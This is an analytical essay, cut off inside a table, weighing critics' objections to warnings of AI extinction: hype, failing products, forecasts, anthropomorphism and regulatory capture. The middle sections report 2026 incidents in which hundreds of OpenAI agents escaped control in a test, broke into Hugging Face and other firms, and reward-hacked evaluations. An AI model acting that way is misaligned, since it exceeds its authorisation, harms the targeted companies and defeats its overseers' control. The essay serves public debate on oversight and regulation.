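Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term has never named a coherent set of technologies. The computer scientist John McCarthy coined it for a grant proposal, to tie together the problems he and his colleagues hoped to study at Dartmouth in 1956. People now apply it to programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, translate, recommend films, match faces and generate text. Bender writes that these are separate systems, each built for its purpose, whereas a single system that did all this would look as if it could learn anything.

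On this view, nobody can say what the extinction statement is about. Readers may picture a single, increasingly powerful technology that combines one program's skill at chemistry with another's fluency in language. The complaint is fair, since the statement doesn't define AI, but the statement's supporters could answer it by using a more specific phrase, such as "systems that carry out long tasks on computers without supervision". The argument Häggström set out applies to any machine that is good enough at certain skills, whatever we call it.

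Bender also argues that we understand text by imagining the writer's mind and working out what the writer must have meant. We do this by reflex, even when there is no writer. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a simple program that mostly turned a user's statements back into questions, and his own secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Today's chatbots are far more complex, but Bender thinks their users make the same mistake by reading reasoning into a string of likely next words.

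This is a good explanation of why people overstate AI's agency. If we would imagine a mind behind any fluent text, fluency is poor evidence of a mind. But the explanation does less to settle questions about ability, because some results don't depend on how a reader interprets the text, such as whether a chatbot's program runs or whether an intruder gets into a computer.

Bender worries that, in practice, talk of machine minds lets people avoid blame. In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that a chatbot named Diella would count as a cabinet minister and make decisions on public contracts. The stated aim was to prevent corruption. Bender replies that if the decisions require judgement, as they very probably do, then the officials responsible are shirking the duty people elected them to perform.

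### Software that fails at its job

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that much of the AI that companies and governments use doesn't work. Michigan's MIDAS system, for example, falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases as unemployment benefit fraud. One of the accused, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

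From a public database of more than 800 incidents, Raji and colleagues kept 283 from the years 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology itself had caused the harm. They sorted the failures into four groups:

- **Impossible tasks:** in 2020 researchers announced software that would infer from a person's face whether he was a criminal, although no plausible connection exists between the two.
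- **Engineering failures:** Idaho cut the assistance of disabled people with a formula whose designers had thrown out two-thirds of their records as faulty.
- **Failures after release:** asked what to do when somebody has a seizure, Google's search engine returned a list of things *not* to do.
- **Communication failures:** a start-up called ScaleFactor sold AI to replace accountants, and employed dozens of accountants to do the work by hand.

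"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" takes the word "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel, who uses it for criticism that exaggerates what a technology can do so that it sounds more dangerous. The paper gives fear of losing control of AI as one example and calls it extremely premature. It argues that anyone who thinks AI will work too well has to accept that "it is a necessary precondition that it works at all".

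People in AI ethics face the same objection. Auditors of hiring software usually check whether it selects enough applicants from each protected group, but rarely check whether it can pick good employees. Equal selection rates offer little reassurance if the software picks no better than chance.

Because Raji and colleagues selected for failures, we can't use their cases to estimate what share of AI systems fail. The cases also end in 2021, before ChatGPT. A bigger problem is that "works" can mean either that a product does the job its owner wants or that a system can do difficult things. A system can work in the second sense and still fail at its job because it does some other difficult thing instead. Raji and colleagues say that fears about alignment assume the industry can make AI carry out any objective it states clearly. That is true of the old story about a machine that obeys a badly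 chosen command, but not of the cleaning robot that switches off its own vision, which is both a defective product and a small alignment failure.

Someone can believe both that AI products are shoddy and that they are dangerous in the way people in AI safety fear. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) lists "product functionality issues" among the risks from malfunctions and reprints a taxonomy of them. Both fields, then, already treat software that fails at its job as a research problem, but they disagree about what it is acceptable to say about it in public.

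### The case against signing

The objection to a joint message about extinction runs as follows:

1. A message that warns of extinction presupposes claims about what AI can do or soon will do.
2. Those claims are false, or nobody has supported them.
3. Whoever signs the message endorses the claims it presupposes.
4. So people who think the claims false or unsupported cannot honestly sign.

The pause letter presupposed more about AI than the extinction statement does. The letter referred to systems with "human-competitive intelligence" and to minds that might replace us. The statement mentions neither present abilities nor minds, though it does imply a weak forecast. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) cites a study in which "superforecasters", people with better than average forecasting records, and other experts put the chance that AI causes human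 extinction this century at 0.38 per cent. With a world population of eight billion, that is about 30 million expected deaths. Someone who accepts this figure thinks extinction very unlikely, but could still want governments to make preventing it a priority.

The statement also does not specify how extinction would come about. A signatory could be thinking of the slow decay described in Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, which does not require superintelligence.

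But the meaning of a message also depends on how readers will predictably understand it. In *The AI Debate Is Happening in a Cocoon*, Myers West and Kak remark that existential risks call science fiction to mind. If someone signs a statement about extinction with slow institutional decay in mind, newspapers will still illustrate it with a picture of the Terminator.

### What the summer of 2026 changed

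Claims about what AI can do usually rest on test results. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a way to score the answers. Some evaluators also estimate how long a task an AI system can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need for it. Both kinds of results have risen steeply, but neither shows how well a system will do in an ordinary job. Bender calls talk of "capabilities" an extrapolation from particular, finite test sets, and she won't accept it without a theory of how a system produces its right answers. Raji and colleagues note that Microsoft claimed in 2018 to have matched human translators from Chinese to English. When other researchers then used whole documents instead of single sentences, the machine did worse than the translators. Estimates of task length have a similar weakness, because evaluators tend to choose tidy tasks that they can score, and most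 jobs don't consist of such tasks.

The incidents of summer 2026 happened on real computers belonging to other people. In late July, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had escaped its control during a test and broken into the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop and can use software tools. A month later, OpenAI published a longer report, and the non-profit research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own. The attack was much larger than anyone had thought. According to Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, more than 1,200 agents were involved, and roughly 700 of them took part in the break-in.

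The Nation lists other incidents. Anthropic disclosed that its agents had hacked four companies, and Meta disclosed that its agents had hacked one. OpenAI acknowledged more cases after outsiders found them. Security researchers allege that there were over two dozen further targets, which OpenAI has not officially confirmed.

It is now hard to maintain that such systems cannot do these things. TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* still says that a language model cannot reason, has no memory and has no model of the world, and attributes the break-in to the simulation of thought and very poor security. Poor security may well have helped, but whatever we call the process, hundreds of copies of a program sustained a coordinated effort that their owner had not authorised. In 2022 Raji and colleagues could call it uncontroversial that loss of control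 was far from being realised, but OpenAI has since, in a limited sense, lost control of these agents for a time.

But the conditions were unusual. The Los Angeles Times article *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) stresses that OpenAI had disabled safeguards that would have prevented the attack, to see what would happen. Olson adds that the company had noticed warning signs months earlier and had not acted on them. Even Futrelle, who finds the reports alarming, grants that the agents showed no superhuman intelligence.

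The incident also supports part of the critics' argument. OpenAI itself attributed it partly to extreme persistence on difficult tasks and to "reward hacking", as with the cleaning robot. The agents were supposed to pass an evaluation but tried to do so in a way nobody wanted, which makes them a failed product by the standard of Raji and colleagues. And if agents will break rules to get a good result on a test, people have another reason to distrust test results.

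Companies may still be overstating what their systems have achieved, even when the systems are impressive. OpenAI said in 2026 that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The Los Angeles Times reports that a mathematician who had been using an OpenAI system on the problem essentially accused the company of plagiarism. OpenAI denied it, but could not rule out that data derived from his group's use had helped to improve its models. A Copenhagen biologist made a similar complaint about an enzyme that Anthropic credited to its model Claude, and Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any users' conversations. Critics can no longer claim that AI in general is mostly a trick, but they can still argue that a particular announcement overstates what a system did.

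### Forecasts of extinction

A break-in by software is far from human extinction, and we can't judge how far from the incidents of 2026. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers behind the independent report, wrote that one of them felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She may have good instincts, but there is no agreed scale for measuring how close an incident such as a hacked website comes to a takeover.

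Published estimates of the risk vary widely. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton called a figure of 10 per cent "not unreasonable", and added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, contrasts this with a project that uses AI systems as forecasters, which put the chance that AI kills about a billion people below 0.5 per cent by 2030 and below 5 per cent by 2050. In 2023, nine expert forecasters gave a 30.5 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200. These forecasts cover different events and dates, which explains some of the spread but surely not all of it.

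Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses influenced by our wishes. She suspects that the superforecasters are nearer the truth, but concludes from the disagreement that we can learn little about the world from the numbers. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation calls such predictions prophecies because they all rest on untestable assumptions about how people would die. He and his colleagues examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. They could not rule out extinction by any of these, but found that someone would have to act to cause it and would face serious obstacles.

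The charge of overstated forecasts is therefore strong against anyone who presents 10 per cent as a finding. But if the assumptions are untestable, a critic who calls the risk imaginary is also making a forecast, with no better support. Critics can much more easily defend the claim that the forecasts are unsupported than the claim that they are false, and the weaker claim may be enough for the argument against signing.

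Until these incidents, no AI system had ever acted on a large scale against its owner's instructions, which was one reason to be confident that the risk was negligible. It is unclear how much losing that reason should change anyone's estimate. As a modest step, Harford suggests forecasting smaller disasters, such as a thousand deaths or a billion pounds lost. People can check those predictions, and might learn something about larger risks from the results.

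### Describing software as a mind

On 29 August 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an account describing the Hugging Face attack as the rise and fall of AI "civilizations". He wrote about what the agents felt, and about members who sacrificed themselves for the rest. Hurley (2026) reports in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* that Anil Seth, who studies consciousness at the University of Sussex, called the account "dangerously misleading". Seth objected only to describing the agents in human terms, and accepted that they had done unexpectedly bad things and that companies needed to test them far more securely.

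His position shows why the incidents can't rebut this objection. However capable the agents turn out to be, nobody has evidence that they felt anything. In the *Los Angeles Times* column, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues that talk of rogue agents escaping from cages hides the responsibility of the people who "failed at engineering safe testing conditions". According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* (2026), the Associated Press now warns journalists that AI systems do not think, feel, want or understand. It advises reporters to explain what a system does, how well it performs, who built it and whom it could affect.

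Goedecke (2026), in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, defends describing the agents in human terms on practical grounds. He says that people who thought of them as human-like could have expected them to divide up work, form a hierarchy and argue, while people who thought of them as parrots needed a new theory for each behaviour. He compares this way of speaking to saying that Amazon "wants" something, which doesn't imply that a company has feelings.

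Goedecke's defence is reasonable for some words, but he picked his examples after the event, and thinking of AI agents as human also produces bad predictions. Mint's *Thinking of AI agents as digital humans is convenient* points out that anybody with a human conscience would have balked at the attack, but the agents did not pause. People who want to keep AI under control have at least as much reason as Bender to avoid that mistake.

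We can also speak of an AI system's goals and still hold its builders responsible. If a dog bites a child, we can say that it was guarding its food and still make the owner pay. Gebru and her co-authors could therefore keep their rule about builders even if the language of goals turned out to be useful. But they have a good case that, in practice, such language makes it easier for builders to shift blame to the system.

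### The quarrel among critics of the industry

Earlier in 2026, The Nation, a magazine of the American left, introduced a special issue on AI by calling scepticism "well-founded and necessary". The issue concentrated on the power of tech billionaires, lost jobs and surveillance. Futrelle's article of 14 September was therefore a change of direction for the magazine, though it was one contributor's article and not an editorial. He attacks progressives who, in his view, dismissed the summer's reports by reflex. Bender argued in 2023 that doomerism is itself hype, because software that could take over the world "must be something amazing". Asked in 2026 to debunk an account of the Hugging Face attack, Gebru answered that she had better things to do than explain that the Cookie Monster isn't real.

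Futrelle's strongest point is that outside investigators brought much of the evidence to light, so critics can't treat it all as company publicity. He also argues that people can have reason to worry without expecting an apocalypse, since someone with bad intentions could direct the same kind of swarm at a water plant. He wants aggressive regulation. His argument works well against people who deny that the incidents matter, but it gives no reason to accept any particular probability of extinction. Others on the left were unmoved, and two days later Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) called extinction a fantasy.

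Philip Ball, writing in Prospect about the same wave of alarm, says that the real counter-argument is about "the framing", not numbers or probabilities. He thinks that AI could do great damage in the hands of malicious people and that its risks are already "very real". But he rejects the assumption that the people who build AI must know best what it will do to us. He quotes Bender, who wants many other kinds of expertise in the discussion, and Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London and fears that rules built around a fantasy will miss where power lies. Ball also considers "artificial general intelligence" an arbitrary idea, a bundle of whatever abilities are technically feasible and commercially useful.

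Ball is right that Coxon's and Hubinger's posts are evidence of little more than what they believe. But how the risk should be framed depends partly on how probable it is. If we somehow learned that the chance of extinction was 10 per cent, a message that left it out would be badly framed. When Stilgoe speaks of a "future fantasy", he assumes that the chance is very low. Only Ball's points about who gets to define the problem and about the habit of treating a commercial product as a rival species hold whatever the chance is.

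### From a message to a demand

People often sign petitions despite clumsy wording, so a signature doesn't always endorse the whole message. Gebru and her co-authors were nonetheless dismayed at how many computing professionals had signed the pause letter, and at the favourable coverage. Their concern was reasonable, because newspapers print the names and leave out the reservations. Someone who signs a long letter full of proposals can say that she signed for the proposals. The extinction statement makes no proposals, so a signature on it can hardly mean anything except agreement that the risk deserves priority.

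Someone who considers that risk negligible can't honestly sign, and she need not change her mind because of the events of 2026. Someone who only distrusts the percentages could sign. So could someone who only dislikes talk of machine minds, if the text avoids it.

A law does not need to mention extinction. Shared demands should be for measures that would still make sense if the disputed claims were false. The disclosure rules that Gebru and her co-authors asked for meet this standard. So does a duty to keep agents securely contained during tests, because the break-ins happened whether or not anything worse follows. Raji and colleagues point out that the US Federal Trade Commission can already act against misleading claims about a product without proving intent to deceive. People in AI safety could ask it to act against a company that exaggerates how well it controls its models.

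Some critics of hype already separate their doubts about extinction from the question of whether to regulate AI. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* describes the alarm of September 2026 as another cycle of "hype and mania", but also calls it good news that lawmakers are talking seriously about regulation. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* asks why private companies should have so much power "whether or not" AI causes human extinction.

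A ban on training larger models is harder to justify without the forecast, because it would require large sacrifices and much of the case for making them depends on how dangerous the next models would be. Someone in AI ethics might still support the ban because training uses so much electricity. But she would want to limit electricity use, while her ally in AI safety would want to limit capability, so they would still have to agree on which models the law should stop.

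## The objection that warnings of extinction serve AI companies

Some critics think that AI companies profit from warnings of extinction, so keeping extinction out of a law would not satisfy them. Timnit Gebru made this case repeatedly in the autumn of 2026. In a Democracy Now! interview on 1 October, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accused Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei of "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should be discussing "faulty, unreliable systems". She said they were lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" to escape liability under existing laws. She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it.

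Gebru claims that warnings sell the product, shift blame from the company to the machine, and help companies get rules that suit them. Any of these claims could be true without the others, and they count against different kinds of cooperation.

### Warnings as advertising

The advertising claim works like this:

1. A company's leaders say that their systems, or the next ones, could destroy humanity.
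2. Listeners infer that anything so dangerous must be extraordinarily capable.
3. Investors fear missing out, customers want the product, and armed forces want it before their enemies have it.
4. So the company gains from the warning, whether or not it is true.

Critics made this objection well before 2026. Nature's 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to develop AI and encourages investment. In May 2026 Emily Bender told the BBC that the companies' warnings were "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

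Gebru gave the podcaster Gil Duran a longer version of this objection in November (Duran, 2026, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*). She says the warnings carry a "coded message" that the machine god will bring utopia if the good guys control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She thinks OpenAI and Anthropic intensified their warnings because they were preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted defence contracts.

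Part of her evidence is a conversation in 2015, when she asked Musk why he worried about AI and not climate change. He answered that climate change would not kill every human but AI could. The story shows that Musk has said this for a long time, but it fits less well with the idea that he says it to sell something, since OpenAI did not exist until the end of that year and Anthropic was founded six years later. Gebru would probably answer that Musk and other billionaires have talked this way for as long as they have invested in AI.

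A bigger problem with her remark about share sales is that, unless somebody shows that demand for the shares was weak, her theory fits whatever the companies do. She says they were amplifying the danger because the sales were coming, and that they now use the danger as an excuse not to go ahead. Both may be true, since a company might exaggerate to attract buyers and then, if buyers hold back, look for a dignified reason to postpone.

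The second step is doubtful too. Customers usually want a product that does what they tell it to, so a company's warning that it may not be able to control its product is a poor selling point. In *AI Could Be Dangerous*, Adam Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman, says that Altman's apocalyptic predictions signalled to investors that they must not miss the boom, but he also traces much of the public backlash against data centres to those predictions. To find out which effect is larger, someone would have to compare orders and investment after a warning with those after an impressive demonstration that came without one.

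If warnings of extinction work as advertising for AI companies, we learn less from hearing them, though they may still be true. Suppose a company would warn of extinction nine times in ten if the danger were real, and six times in ten if it were not, because warnings bring in money. Someone who had put the chance of real danger at 1 per cent should then raise it to about 1.5 per cent on hearing the warning. If the company would warn equally often either way, she should ignore the warning. She has no reason to *lower* her estimate in either case.

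Some executives' warnings are also rather poor advertising. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, who signed the 2023 extinction statement, told Fortune (2026) that the chance of extinction is "not zero" and that anything more precise would be a guess.

Many of the people who warn of extinction have no AI to sell. In the spring of 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a lifelong opponent of corporate power, hosted a panel on the existential threat of AI with Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had organised the pause letter. Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, treat the panel as part of the senator's "descent into doomerism". They may think he is badly wrong, but it would be hard to say that he is trying to win business for OpenAI. Gebru herself compares the spread of the idea to a zombie biting one person after another, which allows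 for sincere believers who don't profit from it. Her comparison is about how people came to hold the belief, and true beliefs can spread this way as well as false ones.

If warnings of extinction work as advertising for AI companies, people in AI ethics have good reason not to sign them alongside AI executives, but much less reason to reject a statement that Sanders signs and Altman doesn't.

### Moving the blame to the machine

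The claim about blame extends Melanie Mitchell's complaint that talk of escaping agents hides the people responsible. Readers who ask how anyone can control such machines forget to ask who ran the test and why it had internet access. Politicians then feel less pressure to hold the company responsible.

*AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations* (Ringer, 2026) calls this laundering responsibility and uses the break-in at Hugging Face as an example. In another example, twenty-seven winners of the Fields Medal signed a declaration called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". Ringer points out that, despite the title, the mathematicians were complaining about companies rather than software, because companies use famous open problems as showpieces and rush out the results. Gebru makes the same point about ethics. *Warnings Ignored* (shewritesai) quotes her as saying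 that when people speak of something powerful enough to have its own agency, "we are asking the machine to be ethical".

This is a plausible account of how people read, but after the Hugging Face incident plenty of commentators blamed OpenAI anyway. *AI Experts Say That the 'Rogue AI' Scare Was Overblown* (2026), published by the conservative site Townhall, quotes the founder of an AI software company as saying that the agents "did exactly what they were told to do" without adequate containment. The article argues that the people responsible should be held legally accountable. Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who resigned in September, believed the machines were dangerous and still accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". These people have strong opinions about AI, so they tell us little about ordinary newspaper readers. An experiment could test how ordinary readers respond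 by giving two groups the same story, one with "the AI escaped" and the other with "OpenAI failed to contain its software", and asking each group who should be held responsible.

A company cannot easily shift legal blame to its AI, because nobody can collect damages from a language model. Someone who sues for negligence generally has to show that the company could have foreseen the harm and failed to take reasonable care. If its chief executive has spent years telling the public that such systems may slip out of control, foreseeability should be easier to show. The company could still argue that nobody could have predicted this particular behaviour, and it might win, but its lawyers would find the warnings awkward to explain.

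This objection is about wording, since a warning of extinction can name the people taking the risk, as Coxon's did, and the phrase "the algorithm decided" can hide an official's responsibility even when nobody has mentioned extinction. The two groups could draft a joint message that makes companies the subject of its sentences. Gebru would still reject its forecast of extinction, but for other reasons.

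### Two opposite charges of capture

Gebru's charge of capture needs more steps:

1. Company leaders warn of a danger unlike anything that existing law deals with.
2. Officials conclude that only the people who build the systems understand it.
3. They turn to the companies for rules.
4. The companies offer to police themselves, or propose rules they can easily meet.
5. These arrangements take the place of stricter laws and of liability for ordinary damage.

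The last step does most of the harm. If a company polices itself and also remains fully liable, the public has lost little.

Writers on the American right make a charge that sounds similar but is nearly the reverse of Gebru's. Townhall's *What’s Really Behind the Call to Regulate AI* (2026) argues that the "oligarchs" of AI want licences, compulsory evaluations and approved auditors, because every rule creates fixed costs that OpenAI can absorb and "three guys in a garage" cannot. Gebru expects the warnings to produce too little binding law, whereas Townhall expects too much. Evidence for one charge is often evidence against the other, so the two together don't show that everybody agrees about capture. Both do hold that the companies would like protection from lawsuits, a claim that can be checked against legal texts.

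### What the companies signed and supported

On 29 September 2026, two days before Gebru's interview with Democracy Now!, President Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed a White House accord. The blogger thezvi, in *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety*, reprints the text. Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and OpenAI all signed. They agreed that each company developing the most advanced models should

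- monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially around cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and keep them from hacking into other systems;
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
- bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and see that somebody fixes the problems.

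The signatories set no deadlines or penalties and did not promise to publish the auditors' findings. Asked whether the accord was binding, Trump said it was "morally binding". Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster" in Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). But Londono (2026), writing for the free-market Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the accord as a path towards a standard of self-regulation.

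So Gebru is right about the fourth step, since the companies are policing themselves with the government's approval. The fifth is less clear, because the accord contains nothing about liability, and anyone who could sue OpenAI before it can still do so. The closest the accord comes to a legal favour is a sentence in which the companies agree to meet regularly to set standards. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and thezvi thinks the sentence comes close to a waiver in practice, although the law has not formally changed. He is pleased about this because he wants the companies to coordinate on safety. Somebody worried about regulatory capture could read the same sentence as permission for the largest firms to write the rules together.

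The accord might also have made stricter laws less likely. House Speaker Mike Johnson favours voluntary commitments, while other members of Congress have introduced bills with mandatory safeguards. But it is hard to blame talk of extinction for this, because Trump wanted light rules long before the alarm of September. He repealed his predecessor's order on AI risks on the first day of his second term, and later signed one aimed at blocking state regulation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). Amodei had just asked the government for new rules, and he got a voluntary pledge. Some executives may be insincere when they request rules, since they risk nothing by asking a president who won't make them.

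OpenAI has also asked for legislation. In June 2026 it published *A blueprint for a federal framework*, which says that choices about advanced AI should go through democratic processes. Khan (2026) explains in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that one of the blueprint's proposals, a "reverse federalism", would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. This goes beyond self-policing, but whether it would restrain OpenAI depends on whether states could still pass stricter laws, which a federal minimum would allow and a federal maximum would prevent.

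The two California bills that OpenAI and Anthropic backed, SB 813 and AB 1405, differ on the point that concerns Gebru and Townhall. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have had the state's attorney general authorise private organisations to certify AI models. If a certified model then injured someone or damaged their property, its developer could have used the certificate as a defence in court. This closely matches the fifth step. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct, and would have let members of the public report those who broke them. It would not have limited anyone's liability, and it would have made it harder to hire a compliant auditor. Legislators often rewrite bills, so support for SB 813 is good evidence of capture only if the version a company supported still contained the defence.

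A coalition could therefore support AB 1405 and reject the certificate defence without first agreeing on why Altman talks about extinction.

### The money in reassurance

Companies can also profit by playing down the danger. In October 2026 the Los Angeles Times visited an investors' meeting in San Francisco, part of a week of events organised by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm whose head advises Trump on technology. Founders and investors there said that the government's hands-off approach would mean higher profits for companies that build AI for defence and security. One speaker said that $13.5 billion of American defence spending will go to autonomous systems and AI. Gebru may be right that OpenAI and Anthropic want some of that money, but these investors expected to make it without warnings of extinction.

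Companies' positions on safety don't always match what their leaders say about extinction. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned a joint body to set safety standards, and thezvi reports that Meta, xAI and Nvidia actively opposed it, even though Musk, who owns xAI, has warned about extinction for longer than almost anyone in the industry. If we dismiss warnings because the speaker has something to gain, we also have to dismiss the reassurances of Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, and we learn nothing about whether extinction is a real risk.

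The largest firms have better access to government, whatever they say about the risk. In early August the government called OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to the White House to discuss how it would regulate the most advanced models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller laboratories were unhappy about the secrecy. Gebru made a related complaint to CNN that when AI is treated only as a matter of national security, decisions about it can drop out of public debate. Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* summarises her argument. She and the owners of small AI companies share this grievance, though for very different reasons.

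### Warnings from inside the companies

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, warns that companies might soon automate AI research, and that AI could then advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing that process. It does not ask for a slowdown now, or ask the signatories' employers to do anything. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

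People who trust the signatories will conclude that each company would prefer a slower race but would fall behind if it slowed down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment that no single actor is willing to stop unilaterally. People who distrust the signatories will notice that their employers are in front and that an agreed pace might keep them there. Townhall adds that these companies could slow down whenever they liked, but that barely answers Gao's point that slowing down alone puts a company at a disadvantage and may achieve little. Still, the request in the letter required almost no sacrifice from the companies, so it fits both readings about equally well. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, came closer to requesting a sacrifice when he wrote that he wanted the laboratories to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

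Coxon's case is different because his warning cost him at least his salary. Forlini (2026) complains in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon never explained what anyone should do, though the Los Angeles Times reports that he called for a pause.

Within days of Coxon's posts, Amodei published a long essay that asked the industry to slow down and the government to make new rules, and within another day Altman and Musk had agreed with him. Kinzinger doesn't say that anyone staged this, but he finds the sequence suspiciously convenient. It looks less sudden given that Amodei and senior scientists at OpenAI had already endorsed the idea of pacing in the July letter. At most, the timing suggests that Amodei saw a good moment to speak. A company can exploit a warning it had no part in producing without making Coxon any less sincere.

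To tell the readings apart, we would need to watch what the people issuing the warnings do when a measure would hurt them. If the warnings are mainly a business strategy, we would expect the companies to support certificates that protect them in court and oppose any regulator who could stop their own next model. If their leaders mean what they say, we would expect them to accept such a regulator even while they are ahead, and to say the same things in private messages as in public essays. Critics should also write down their predictions beforehand, so that they can't count a share sale and its cancellation as equally good evidence for their view.

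A few insiders have asked for measures their companies might oppose. David Robinson, who resigned from a leading role on OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that the accord is "no substitute for hard law". He and Gebru could both oppose a law that lets a company avoid paying damages by pointing to an audit or a voluntary promise.

They might well disagree after that. Gebru wants existing laws applied, and liability works well enough when a victim survives to sue and the company can afford to pay. After an extinction there would be no claimant and no court. Anyone who takes that possibility seriously needs rules that bind a company before it trains or releases a model. Such rules differ from both the self-regulation Gebru attacks and the liability she wants enforced.

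## Whether concern about extinction draws attention from present harms

Someone can accept that a warning of extinction is sincere, and might even be true, but still wish people would talk about it less. In May 2023, soon after Geoffrey Hinton left Google, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) of the Oxford Internet Institute asked readers to "focus our attention on problems of today". In June, an editorial in *Nature* compared the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand". Price (2024) quotes that phrase in *Big bang, low bar* in order to attack it. A committee of the British House of Lords later called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

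They all make the distraction claim, which is that attention to existential risk reduces the attention, money or political action devoted to addressing present harms. The claim could be true even if nobody intends this effect.

Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that concern about extinction can draw attention from other problems because people and institutions have finite attention and take cues from each other about where to direct it. But this doesn't establish which problems lose attention, and the essay's main concern was subjects outside AI, such as climate change and pandemics. Häggström describes two possibilities. AI safety and AI ethics might draw on a fixed pool of attention, so that one field's gain is the other's loss. Or interest in one might make people care more about the effects of AI in general, possibly enough to leave the other field better off.

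### Share, amount and what would have happened anyway

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people pay 100 units of attention to the dangers of AI, 60 of them to present harms. Then warnings of extinction make the news, and the total rises to 300. If 30 per cent of that goes to present harms, their share has halved, but the attention they get has risen to 90 units. A critic could therefore be right that extinction has taken over the conversation, measured by share, even though present harms get more attention than ever.

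Neither of them has shown whether the warnings did any damage, because that depends on what would have happened without the warnings. If ChatGPT alone would have raised the total to 200 units, with 60 per cent still going to present harms, they would have received 120, and the warnings reduced that by 30. If the total would have reached only 120, present harms would have received 72, and the warnings added 18.

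The share of AI attention that goes to extinction matters less if the total can grow. A person can worry about two things at once, and an editor can make room for more AI stories by printing fewer about something else. But a legislature has limited time in a session, so an hour spent on one bill is more likely to take time from another. The claim that concern about extinction distracts from present harms therefore needs separate evidence for individuals, the press and legislatures.

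| Version | What we would observe if it were true |
|---|---|
| Public concern | People who have just read about extinction worry less about bias or lost jobs than similar people who have not |
| Press coverage | When stories about extinction multiply, newspapers print fewer about present harms than they otherwise would |
| Research money and talent | Funders and researchers who would have worked on present harms move to extinction |
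| Legislators' time | Bills on extinction get hearings and votes, while bills on present harms wait or fail for lack of time |

### Experiments on public concern

The best evidence concerns the public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three online experiments with 10,800 participants in all: 3,000 Americans in February 2024; 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May; and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited everyone through Prolific, a website where people take part in research, and balanced the samples for gender and ideology. They registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three studies.

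Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. One group read five headlines with opening sentences about existential threats from AI, another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the style uniform, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

Participants then rated statements about what AI might do. "Capability" meant how likely AI was to cause an outcome or be capable of causing it, "likelihood" meant the chance of the outcome within ten years, and "impact" meant how significant it would be if it happened. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines in points on the rating scale. The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. It is adjusted here because Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses. Researchers usually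 look for a value below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Study and scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
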